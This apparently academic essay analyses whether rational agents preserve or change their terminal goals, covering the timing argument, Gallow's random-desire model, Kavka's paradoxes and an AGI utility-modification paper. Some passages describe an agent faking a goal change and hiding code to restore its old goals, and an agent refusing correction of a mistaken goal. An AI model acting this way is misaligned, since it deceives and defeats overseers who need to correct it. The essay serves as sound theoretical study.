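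One attraction of the wide-scope reading is that it doesn't require people with terrible ends to pursue them. Raz observes in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. Yet the narrow-scope reading seems to require him to poison the victim. Under the wide-scope reading, he can comply by giving up the goal of murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* draws a related distinction between what it would be coherent for someone to intend and what she has reason to intend, and says we can expect the two to differ at least sometimes.

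The wide-scope reading also has a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the symmetry objection. The three ways to satisfy the requirement don't seem equally rational. Giving up the belief that you need paint seems less rational than either buying the paint or giving up on painting the wall. Similarly, dropping an important end merely because the means are a nuisance might seem less rational than taking those means.

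On Marian's second day, neither reading requires anything of her, because she no longer intends to paint the wall. The readings differ on the first day, when she still has the goal. If keeping the goal counts as a means to it, the narrow-scope reading requires her to press the button, while the wide-scope reading also allows her to drop the goal immediately. The wide-scope reading suits Southan and colleagues because it treats giving up an end as a way of complying with means-rationality.

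### The delay objection

But Marian still has her goal all afternoon, while she is deciding to leave the button alone, and loses it only that night. Critics of the article say she is irrational that afternoon, because she wants the wall to be blue, knows it won't be unless she presses the button, and doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this and named it the delay objection.

They accept the principle behind it in most cases. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first day, knowing that she could not replace them, she would violate means-rationality at that moment, even though she would not need them until the next day. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian lost her brushes, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and unable to paint it, but if she lost her goal, she would no longer want a blue wall. By the time she failed to paint the wall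 blue, she would not be failing to achieve any goal she still had.

The critics reply that this misplaces the irrationality. A person who takes every sensible step but fails through bad luck is not irrational, while someone who neglects an obvious step is irrational even if she succeeds by a fluke. Rationality depends on taking the means she believes to be necessary when she has to take them. Keeping the goal is one of those means, and Marian has to secure it on the first day, while she still has the goal.

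This reply seems right, because the reason given for the exception would excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her house to go to her niece when she dies. She knows this will happen only if she signs her will, but she doesn't sign it. By the time the house goes to somebody else, she will be dead and have no goals, so her goal will never go unmet while she has it. Yet she is plainly failing to take the means to something she wants now. If having no unmet goal later does not excuse her, it is hard to see why it should excuse Marian.

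Marian is still irrational under the wide-scope requirement. On the first afternoon she intends that the wall be blue, believes that pressing the button is necessary, and does not intend to press it, which is the combination the requirement forbids. She could satisfy the requirement by giving up the goal immediately, but she doesn't. One could answer that deciding not to press the button is giving up the goal, but then she has already lost the goal by the afternoon and the button no longer matters.

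The lawyer is in a better position than Marian. Suppose she thinks about her life and stops wanting the partnership as a result. If she never foresaw this, there was no time when she wanted the partnership, believed she had to protect that want, and declined to do so. She went straight from having the end to not having it, which the wide-scope requirement allows. The timing argument is therefore more convincing for goals that people drop than for goals they knowingly arrange to lose.

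Another reason to be careful with the step from "at no time irrational" to "not irrational" is the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view, discussed by Andreou (2023), that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose Marian had a year to paint the wall, and took each day off because one day makes no difference. No single day off need be a mistake, but at the end of the year the wall is still unpainted. If Tenenbaum is right, failing to find a moment when Marian was irrational doesn't prove that she was rational. But his view doesn't prove that she was irrational in the original case, where she loses the goal halfway through. In the year-long case she has the goal throughout, so her pursuit of it can be faulted over the whole period.

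### What counts as failing

Another objection is that the goal itself should take priority over who has it and when. Marian wants a blue wall, not just a blue wall for as long as she wants one, and ceasing to care would not get the wall painted.

Another of the article's examples concerns Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake that a friend offers her. By the goal she had on Monday, abandoning it led to one failure, and keeping it would have led to none. Southan and colleagues count no failures in either case, because the goal Ronya failed by declining the cake was no longer hers.

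We can write these two ways of counting as utility functions. Let u subtract one point each time Ronya declines cake. Let w subtract one point each time she declines cake while having the goal of eating it. Under u, keeping the goal scores 0 and abandoning it scores −1, so Ronya should keep it. Under w, both options score 0, so she may choose either.

However, the tie under w breaks if Ronya might fail at her goal while she still has it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will absent-mindedly say no to the cake even if she keeps the goal. Keeping it then has an expected score of −0.1 under w, while abandoning it still scores 0. So under w, she should abandon the goal, along with any other goal that carries some risk of failure. An agent that cared only about never failing at its own goals would do best to have none. The hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues have a similar problem,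 since they rewrote their utility functions to guarantee a perfect score.

Some critics conclude that the timing argument must assume an agent that does not judge the future by its current utility function. Others think it assumes a very short-sighted agent, like a paperclip maker that counts only today's clips and so loses nothing by adopting a different goal for tomorrow.

Southan and colleagues do not accept either description. Marian's plan covers two days, so she is not short-sighted in the critics' sense. They claim only that abandoning a goal leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied, not that an agent should seek to satisfy whatever goals it ends up with. They also think an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still regard that goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has the goal.

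This last suggestion is coherent, but a vNM agent cannot assign "irrelevant" as a value. By the completeness axiom, Marian must be able to compare an unpainted wall she no longer cares about with every other outcome. Suppose a blue wall has utility 1 for her, an unpainted wall that she still wants to be blue has utility 0, and an unpainted wall she has stopped caring about has utility c. If pressing the button would give her a 90% chance of finishing, the expected utility is 0.9 if she presses it and c if she doesn't. She should therefore press it if c is below 0.9 and leave it alone if c is above 0.9.

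The vNM axioms allow any value of c, and people's wants seem to vary in the same way. If you plan to have curry tonight but no longer fancy it by evening, you have lost nothing, so c is high, and an agent with a goal like this can let it lapse without being irrational. A father who wants his daughter to be safe would usually be horrified by the prospect of ceasing to care and leaving her in danger, so c is very low. An agent with a goal like his would be making a mistake by its own present standard if it let the goal lapse.

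The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by a goal. For Southan and colleagues, a terminal goal is any end that an agent pursues for its own sake, and the agent need not want to keep it. Some of their critics mean something closer to a lasting desire, which steers the agent towards whatever it expects to bring about the desired outcome. Such a desire would also steer the agent away from deciding to lose it. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments depend on goals of this second sort. The timing argument shows that not every terminal goal has to be like that, but it does not show that an agent whose goal is like that could rationally give it up.

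### Permissible and likely

Even if the timing argument succeeded completely, it would not show that agents often abandon their goals. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, an online defence of the argument, grants that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually the rational thing to do. It denies only that abandoning the goal is irrational. Similarly, the rules of chess allow a player to resign a drawn position, but we would not expect many players to do so.

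So agents might generally keep their goals even if rationality does not require it. They might do so out of habit, because they believe the goals are right, or because someone built them that way. Defenders of the timing argument accept this, but they reject the claim that instrumental rationality alone guarantees goal preservation in every rational agent, however alien.

An agent can also benefit from keeping its goals and still not try to protect them. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that claims like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means raising the probability that the agent achieves it, then keeping the goal usually promotes it. But many things that promote an agent's goals aren't worth what the agent would have to give up for them. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a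 billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, guarding against goal change may not be worth what the agent would have to give up to do it.

### What happens when desires are random

Gallow also investigated how likely an agent is to preserve its desires when we know nothing about them. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, who always maximises expected utility according to her current desires. He represented those desires by a utility function D over possible worlds. He then treated D as randomly drawn and asked which choices Sia would probably make.

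"Random" here means that, before the draw, we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. Our probabilities are also symmetric around that expected value, so a world is as likely to exceed it by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Finally, these values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another.

Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia's desires in a one-off decision are just as likely to make option A more rational than option B as the reverse, whatever the options are. This need not hold when she decides whether to keep or change her desires, because that decision is followed by a later choice.

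In his example, Sia first chooses whether to keep her desires or change them. If she keeps them, she will then choose between two prizes, a and b. If she changes them, her new desires will make her choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize and is equally likely to prefer a or b. If she prefers a, she will get it either way and is indifferent to the change. If she prefers b, she wants to keep her desires. She has no reason to change them in either case.

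Now suppose Sia may also care whether her desires change. Gallow thinks this is more realistic, because an agent's choices are part of the world. Sia might, for instance, like the idea of becoming someone new. She could then bring about one of three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. She will change her desires only if the third is best by her present desires. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep her desires.

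If we also assume that the numbers for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so the probability that she keeps them is 2/3. If there were ten prizes instead of two, and her new desires would still lead her to just one of them, ten of the eleven outcomes would involve keeping her desires, and the probability would rise to 10/11. Sia is biased towards preservation because she can later use her present desires to choose the best of several outcomes, whereas the new ones would lead her to an outcome that was fixed without regard to what she now wants.

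Gallow proved several general propositions about one-off choices, but he argued for desire preservation from the two-stage example rather than from a theorem about all decisions. He suggested that the same mechanism should operate in many other decisions, but he could not say how often the bias would appear because he knew of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. In a complicated case, other considerations may also outweigh the bias.

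The independence assumption also matters, because it implies that Sia's preference for a over b in futures where she keeps her desires is no evidence of which she prefers in futures where her desires change. Few people are like that. A father who wants his daughter to be safe also wants her to be safe in futures where he has stopped caring. Gallow made the assumption because he was granting, for the sake of argument, that an agent could have any desires at all. He acknowledged that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other particular desire.

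His result does not settle the dispute over the timing problem, because Sia judges every future by her current desires, including futures in which she no longer has them. For such an agent, giving up a goal is a mistake whenever keeping it has higher expected utility. But the random draw does include goals of the kind Southan and colleagues have in mind. Some of the possible desire functions make Sia indifferent to which prize she gets once her desires have changed, and the bias towards preservation is an average over all the functions, including these.

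An average over possible desires is also weak evidence about any particular agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises this objection, which it calls "motivational inertness", against a related argument by Turner and colleagues. They inferred that agents tend to avoid being shut down from what holds for most value functions. The paper objects that an agent will act on the values it has, so knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of those values tells us little about its behavior. Sia's probability of 2/3 likewise describes our ignorance of her desires, and once we know them, we can work out directly whether she would change them.

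In some decisions, an agent can serve its goal only by changing it. Gallow describes one in which an agent, Sia, repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and her only goal is to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing the left button gives her the sole goal of pushing the right one, and pushing the right button gives her the sole goal of pushing the left. If she has five turns and starts with the left button, she will alternate between the two and push the left one three times. She could preserve her goal by pushing the right button every time, but then she would never push the left one.

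## When the current utility function recommends its own replacement

In Gallow's two-button example, Sia serves her goal best by letting it change. So an agent that judges everything by its current utility function will normally keep that function, but it can sometimes favour a change. In most of the cases that philosophers and AI researchers discuss, this is because other agents will treat the agent better if it wants something different.

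### Three conditions

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, studied such cases for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their reasoning applies to any expected-utility maximiser. They give three conditions that they expect to hold in most cases where an agent would want to change its utility function:

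1. The agent expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. The agent cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but that it will usually hold only if the other two do. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has little to gain from their good opinion, and if nobody can see that an agent's goals have changed, nobody will treat it differently because of the change.

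There is an argument that the first condition can never hold. Suppose π is the best way to behave according to the old utility function, and π′ is the best according to the new one. If π′ would serve the old function better than π, then π wasn't the best, and the agent should switch to π′ and keep its old function. Miller and colleagues reply that changing the utility function can be part of the better behaviour. They imagine a gunman who scans your utility function and will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change it. You can't satisfy him by behaving differently, because he is checking what you want.

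### A partner who can check

An agent has enough wire for 100 paperclips, and its utility function u counts only paperclips. A partner who likes staples offers to triple the agent's wire, making it enough for 300 paperclips, if the agent will use half the total for staples. The agent would promise this. But once it had the wire, it would break the promise, because u ranks 300 paperclips above 150 paperclips and some staples. The partner can predict this and doesn't deliver the wire, so the agent makes its 100 paperclips alone.

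Now suppose the partner can inspect the agent's utility function and will deliver the wire if it finds a function v that multiplies the number of clips by the number of staples. (A function that added them would not work, because the agent would then make only staples.) With v, the agent would divide the wire equally and make 150 clips and 300 staples. This outcome scores 150 under u, while refusing scores 100, so the agent adopts v. If the partner insisted on a function that put only 30 per cent of the wire into clips, the agent would make 90 clips and should refuse.

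| | Wire available (in clips) | Share used for clips | Score by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep u | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Adopt a function that gives clips half | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Adopt a function that gives clips 30% | 300 | 30% | 90 |

If the partner multiplies the agent's resources by k, and the new function devotes a share s of them to the old goal, the change pays when

s × k > 1

When the partner triples the wire, the share for clips must therefore be more than a third.

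The same reasoning works for other kinds of goals. The argument for goal preservation assumed that an agent has the same options whether or not it changes its utility function. Here it does not. Let x be the option that u ranks highest if the agent keeps u. Let y be the option the agent would choose if it adopted v, and let z be the one that u would rank highest among the options it would then have. The change pays when u(y) > u(x), which we can also write as

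u(z) − u(x) > u(z) − u(y)

The left side is what the agent gains by having better options, and the right side is what it loses by using v to choose among them. In the example, the better options are worth 200 clips, since the agent could in principle make 300 instead of 100. Choosing by v loses 150 of those 300 clips if half the wire goes to staples, and 210 if 70 per cent does. If the change brings no new options, z is the same as x, the left side is zero, and the agent can never gain from the change.

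When the results are uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities instead of scores. Suppose the partner delivers the wire with probability p, and otherwise leaves the agent with v and its original wire, from which it will make 50 clips. The expected utility of changing is then 150p + 50(1 − p), which is greater than 100 only if p is greater than one half.

The agent would do better still if it could fake the change, collect the wire and make 300 clips. If the partner would walk away on catching it, faking is better than a real change whenever it has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Miller and colleagues expect agents to look for such tricks, and to demand evidence from one another that is hard to fake. One trick is to make a real change but hide code that will later restore the old function. After the change, though, the agent would want to find and delete this code, because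 going back would be a loss by its new function. The effort of this search, and the partner's fear that it might fail, make changing goals less worthwhile.

### Promises, threats and bargains

The partner's offer is an example of a promise that isn't credible, because the agent would have no reason to keep it when the time came. Threats have the same problem, because carrying one out after it has been ignored usually leaves the agent worse off. An agent that visibly came to hate breaking its word could make credible promises and threats.

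A new goal can also help in a negotiation. Suppose two agents must divide $100, and neither gets anything unless they agree. If one changes its utility function so that it hates getting less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both make this change, they will get nothing. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies later. It visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips, so its enemies make them to hurt it, and the world contains more paperclips.

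Becoming incapable of lying can also leave an agent worse off. In another of their examples, an agent must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is. If everyone knows the agent can lie, its claims carry no information, and the attacker always raids the fields. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose a raid reduces the agent's utility by 10 and losing the castle reduces it by 100. An agent that can lie then loses 10 every time, while one that can't loses 50 on average.

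However, an agent may not be free to ignore the option of becoming honest. Once others know that it could make itself hate lying, they may take its failure to do so as a sign that it means to deceive them.

### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might intentionally change its final goals. The first is social signalling, which includes the partner with the wire and most of the examples above. Others use the agent's goals to predict what it will do, so it adopts goals that make a better impression. For instance, it might adopt the final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and let others verify that it has done so.

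Other agents may also care what goals an agent has, regardless of how it acts. For example, a father might be happier if his son not only worked on the family farm but loved it. If the son wants his father to be happy, he has a reason to try to love the farm. Bostrom notes that an agent might also change its goals to frustrate someone's preferences about them.

Some agents have final goals about their own goals. For example, a person may want to become more compassionate for its own sake, regardless of how anyone else responds. Such preferences can also work against change. If an agent cares about keeping its present goals at least as much as about anything it could gain by changing them, no offer to change them will be worth taking.

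The last exception is that an agent may do better by dropping a part of its utility function it will hardly ever use, because a very detailed function takes up memory and time. Suppose our agent has a special rule for valuing titanium paperclips, and storing the rule uses resources that could have made two ordinary clips. There is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will ever find titanium, in which case it would lose the equivalent of 50 clips by not having the rule. Dropping the rule loses half a clip in expectation and gains two, so the agent should drop it. This is a small change of terminal goals, because the agent will now rank some lotteries involving titanium differently.

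Bostrom also discusses people who decide to have a child. They may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. He suggests that some of them already have the final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in this way. Others may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and valuing the child comes with these.

### Coming to enjoy what is useful

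People can also have a reason to change their goals that doesn't depend on what others observe. It is often easier to do something we enjoy than something merely useful. Suppose a woman wants to become an interpreter and needs to read a great deal of Portuguese. While reading is only a means to her career, she manages an hour a week. If she came to love Portuguese novels for their own sake, she would read for ten hours a week. Her ambition therefore gives her a reason to acquire a new terminal goal.

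This reason depends on the limits of human self-discipline. A perfectly disciplined agent would read for ten hours anyway, if that was the best way to become an interpreter, and would gain nothing by enjoying it. The woman also takes a risk, because her love of novels may persist after she qualifies and take time away from her work. By her present goals, she should cultivate it only if the extra reading is worth more than this expected loss.

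Nor can she start loving novels just by deciding to. She would have to do something indirect, such as joining a reading group. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka gives the similar example of a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college, hoping that the habits and values of hard-working classmates will rub off on him. The student treats his own character as something for outside influences to shape. (People may also take up a new end just to have something to live for.)

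### The toxin puzzle and the deterrence paradox

An agent might never need to change its goals if it can act as if it had different ones. Bostrom makes this point about one unusual case, an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that the others had too. But Bostrom says it could get the same result by acting at each moment as if it had that goal.

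In other cases, the difficulty with this suggestion is that the agent may have no reason to keep pretending once it has received the benefit. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a very pure example. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. Once you have been paid, you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

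Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and the illness lowers your utility by 1. You would accept the illness for the money, since that would leave you with 99. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only lower your utility by 1. You know this tonight, so you know that you won't drink, and therefore you can't intend to.

You could avoid this problem by hiring someone to kill you if you didn't drink, or by paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, but the contract forbids such tricks. Kavka concluded that we can't intend things at will, just as we can't believe them at will. Our intentions depend on our reasons for acting, and here you have good reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

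Kavka's earlier work on deterrence describes a case with the same structure but much higher stakes. A nation believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack by its rival. It can't bluff, because spies or leaks would probably reveal the bluff. Yet if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

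Kavka drew three conclusions, each of which he regarded as a paradox:

1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
3. It can therefore be right for such an agent to try to corrupt himself, so that he comes to care more about retribution than about innocent lives.

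Strategists had suggested that a defender could make a threat credible by handing control to a machine, or to someone known to be vengeful. Kavka added that the defender's own future self could play the same role. He also thought that a defender who was already partly corrupt might do wrong by reforming, if reform removed the intention that was preventing the attack.

Some invented figures show why the defender could have reason, given their present values, to adopt worse ones. Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation does another 100. If the defender doesn't intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, so the expected harm is 50 units. If the defender does intend to, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 200, or 2 units. An agent who wants as little harm as possible should therefore prefer to become someone who would retaliate.

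### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier thought the agent could keep its preferences. According to MacIntosh's *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), Gauthier argued in the 1980s that an agent should adopt whichever disposition best serves its preferences, even if it will later stop the agent from maximising. The acts that follow from that disposition are then rational too. Gauthier called such an agent a constrained maximiser.

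In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier explained this with a story adapted from Hume. Two neighbours would both do better if they helped each other harvest. The first farmer's crops will be ripe next week and the second's a week later, so the second must help first. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and doesn't care about his neighbour or his reputation. Once his crops are in, he will gain nothing by returning the help. His neighbour sees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

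Gauthier thought the first farmer was reasoning badly. The farmer should compare whole courses of action, not only what would be best at each moment. The best outcome for him would be to assure his neighbour sincerely that he will help, and then not do it. But he can't plan this, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere, and Gauthier supposes that he is a poor liar. Of the courses he can choose, the best is to give the assurance and keep it, and this gives him sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

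Gauthier found it unsatisfactory to say that the first farmer is just unlucky, and that harvesting alone may be the best a rational person in his position can do, because being rational, unlike being weak or slow, doesn't remove any of the actions a person could perform. If someone's reasons come from the aim that his life should go well, it would be strange if acting on them successfully made his life go worse than it had to.

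By this time Gauthier was defending only assurances, although he had earlier argued that it could be rational to carry out a threat. If the farmer keeps his word, he is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas a nation that retaliates after its threat has failed ends up worse off, by its own preferences, than if it had never made the threat. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), sided with Kavka against Gauthier on deterrence, though he praised Gauthier for separating the paradoxical cases from ordinary ones.

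### MacIntosh on revising preferences

MacIntosh agreed with Gauthier about what the agent should do but not about why. On Gauthier's view, an agent can act rationally while choosing an option it ranks below another. MacIntosh thought we could avoid this conclusion by applying expected-utility maximisation to ends as well as means. The defender should maximise expected utility by his present preferences when he chooses new ones, and by the new ones when he later decides whether to retaliate.

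Normally, we come to want something because it is valuable, because it is the kind of thing we already like, or because it will help us get something else. MacIntosh adds a fourth reason, that *wanting* it will help us get something else. In his version of the toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays you for coming to want to drink the toxin. You acquire the desire because of the money, but you then want to drink the toxin for its own sake, so you still have a reason to drink it after you have been paid.

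Gauthier's and MacIntosh's agents would both use the wire to make 150 clips and 300 staples. Gauthier's agent would still rank 300 clips higher but would think it had sufficient reason not to make them, while MacIntosh's would no longer rank them higher. MacIntosh's account fits the vNM theorem better, because an agent that satisfies the axioms always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If we also equate preference with choice, as many economists do, the two agents are hard to distinguish when they use the wire.

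MacIntosh proposes that an agent's preferences are rational only if no other set of preferences would do more to bring about what the agent now wants. He illustrates this in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993) with two offers. You want as many of my marbles as you can get, and I am tired of guarding them. In the first offer, I will give you five if you come to want exactly five, because then you will have no reason to steal the rest. You should accept, since otherwise you will get none. In the second, I will give you five only if you come to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks you should accept this offer too, even though you will then have five marbles and wish you had none.

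MacIntosh argues that a rational agent tries to bring about what it wants now, whether or not it will want it later. He denies that the purpose of satisfying a preference is to enjoy the result, an assumption that would make accepting the second offer seem odd. People buy life insurance so that their families will have money after the buyers die and can no longer want or enjoy anything. If it were rational to pursue only what we will still want when we get it, nobody could rationally buy insurance for this reason.

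MacIntosh's argument doesn't work for every kind of goal. Southan and colleagues suggested that a goal's failure may not matter to an agent that has since abandoned it. An agent with goals like that may also not care whether they succeed after it abandons them. It would then have no reason to give up wanting many marbles in order to get five.

An agent also needs some way to make these changes. MacIntosh thinks our preferences may sometimes change by themselves when we see that this would help to satisfy them, much as our beliefs change when we see new evidence. Kavka's remarks about intention make this hard to accept. Most people offered a million dollars to want a day of illness would probably still not want it. But MacIntosh's argument requires only that some method exists, and he mentions pills, conditioning and keeping the right or wrong company. A program that can rewrite its own utility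 function would have an easier method.

Another objection is that a person who adopts very different preferences no longer exists, so he hasn't satisfied his own preferences. MacIntosh's example is a Christ-like leader who takes on the values of Dr Strangelove to deter an attack. He replies that people are by nature able to revise themselves, and that changes they reach by reasoning from their earlier values preserve their identity, while brainwashing might not. Whether identity is preserved matters in the marbles example, because you can't own marbles if you don't exist. It matters less for an agent that only wants there to be more paperclips, whoever makes them.

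### Whether the agent has only followed its old function

One could object that none of these agents has really changed its terminal goals. The agent with the wire adopted v to get more paperclips, so perhaps its goal is still to make paperclips, and it values staples only instrumentally.

The agent's later behaviour shows that it values staples for their own sake. Once it has the extra wire, making staples no longer helps it get more clips. If it valued staples only as a means to clips, it would now make 300 clips. Instead, it makes 150 clips and 300 staples because v ranks that outcome higher. Since u and v rank these two outcomes differently, they represent different terminal goals. The change also has to be real for the plan to work, because a partner who found that the agent cared about staples only as a means would keep the wire.

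MacIntosh answered a similar objection about deterrence, that a rational agent would drop the desire to retaliate once an attack has happened, because the desire has failed to deter. MacIntosh replied that the agent now wants retaliation for its own sake, and no longer has the earlier preference that would make dropping the desire an improvement. This reply distinguishes the reason for acquiring a preference, which may be instrumental, from what the preference is for.

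The objection is right that the agent *chose* its new goal using u alone, without regard to v's own merits. It would also have preferred a goal that sacrificed fewer clips, if the partner would have accepted one. MacIntosh recommends adopting new preferences only as far as they are useful in this way. A defender, for example, should come to want retaliation only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred, since threatening the others would never have done any good.

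### What the changed agent may do later

A more serious worry is that an agent may regret, by its old standard, what it later does with its new goal. Kavka distinguishes between deliberately risking killing someone and risking deliberately killing someone. A driver who rushes a sick passenger to hospital at a dangerous speed does the first, and a gentle boy who joins a violent gang does the second. A defender who makes himself vengeful also takes the second kind of risk, because he will kill on purpose if the threat fails.

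Miller and colleagues describe how a series of changes could end very badly even though the agent had good reason for each one at the time. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to each product. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks from working with it would more than make up for having no paperclips, so they agree, and the original paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

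An agent can allow for a risk like this if it foresees it. Suppose there is a probability r that our agent, after adopting v, will change again and end up with no clips. Adopting v is then worth 150(1 − r), which is greater than 100 as long as r is below a third. But suppose that 1,000 paperclips already exist, that u counts these too, and that an agent which came to hate clips would destroy them all. Keeping u is then worth 1,100 and adopting v is worth 1,150(1 − r), so adopting v is better only if r is below about 4 per cent. This threshold falls as the number of existing clips rises, because the agent would lose those clips too.

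Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its goals, it could also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. The former paperclip maximiser would then refuse to become an enemy of paperclips. However, this safeguard may reduce the trust the agent was trying to gain, because its original goals would still govern which goals it can adopt and might later give it a reason to drop its partner's goal.

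Even with the safeguard, an agent could end up with goals very different from its original ones. If cooperation multiplied its resources by 1,000, devoting just 0.2 per cent of them to paperclips would still double its output. If the alternative were destruction, and so no paperclips, any share above zero would be an improvement. Miller and colleagues think that agents competing fiercely for survival might therefore give up nearly all their original goals in favour of ones that make other agents treat them well. They note that the agents might instead agree to limit how much they change their goals.

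### Why this cannot correct a mistaken goal

All these changes have to be improvements by the agent's current goals, which is a serious limitation if those goals are mistaken. Suppose the designers of the wire-bending agent meant it to count staples, but entered paperclips by accident. It will refuse the correct function unless they offer enough paperclips in return, for example by making 101 elsewhere. But it would just as readily have accepted a function that counted thumbtacks, or one that was indifferent to everything, in exchange for the same 101 paperclips, because whether the new function is correct doesn't affect its decision.

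Some philosophers think that rationality limits which goals an agent can adopt. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon raises the possibility that a truly rational agent can't have senseless and destructive revenge as an end, because rationality may require more than serving whatever ends one has. If so, the defender could not remain rational while becoming vengeful, however much harm this would prevent. But this is a claim about which ends are rational, and it doesn't follow from the agent's current utility function. MacIntosh deliberately leaves the objective value of ends out of his theory, which concerns only what is rational given one's preferences.

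The lawyer who wants a partnership is in the same position as the wire-bending agent. If her firm promotes only people who love tax law, and its partners are good at spotting pretence, her ambition gives her a reason to come to love tax law. It could even give her a reason to want the partnership less, if the firm distrusts people who seem too eager. But her ambition gives her no reason to stop wanting the partnership on the ground that it isn't worth having, because thinking so wouldn't help her get it.

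She might still lose her ambition by accident. Suppose she takes on unpaid work for tenants to impress the partners, and comes to care about the tenants so much that she leaves the firm. She took on the work out of ambition, but if she had known where it would lead, the same ambition would have given her a reason to turn it down.

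## What the axioms require when goals change over time

The vNM theorem is a narrow result about preferences between lotteries. It may seem to conflict with the lawyer's change of goals only because people have read too much into it. To judge whether they have, we need to know what the four axioms imply about an agent whose goals differ from one day to the next.

### Whether a changing utility function breaks the axioms

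In online debates about rational agents, people often claim that an agent whose terminal goals change over time violates the vNM axioms, and that a function that changes shouldn't be called a "utility function". Some writers make permanence part of the definition. The forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* uses "VNM-agent" for an entity that maximises a fixed utility function forever, unless something interferes with its physical circuitry.

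The axioms don't require preferences to stay the same over time. Each of the four is a condition on a single preference relation, ≽, which ranks lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok on Monday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam on Tuesday. Her preferences on the two days form two relations, ≽₁ and ≽₂. If both relations satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees her a utility function for each day, u₁ for Monday and u₂ for Tuesday. The change from one to the other violates no axiom, because no axiom constrains how ≽₁ and ≽₂ relate.

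Transitivity forbids a cycle only among preferences that she has at the same time. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok on Monday, Bangkok to Amsterdam on Tuesday, and Amsterdam to Cardiff on Wednesday, the three preferences look like a violation when pooled, but she may never have had more than one of them at a time. An observer who saw only one choice a day couldn't tell whether her preferences were cyclical or changing.

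*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another forum post, describes the theorem's setting as having no decision trees and no history. A preference relation compares two options, and the agent making the comparison has no past or future.

Some philosophers want rational preferences to be consistent across different decisions. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim discusses an experiment in which college students compared two job offers. One job paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and the other paid $36,500 with 5 days. When the students chose between them, most took the higher salary. Later they were asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as good as the first job, and most named a figure above $36,500. That answer implies they should have preferred the job with more holiday. Psychologists have found many such reversals, and some conclude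 that people construct preferences as they need them.

These students would be irrational under a requirement that Kim calls Global Coherence, which says that a person must have one coherent set of preferences for every decision problem they could face. Kim rejects this requirement, arguing that no human could consider every possible state of the world. But even Global Coherence is synchronic, meaning that it applies to the preferences a person has at one time. Someone could satisfy it on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different set of preferences.

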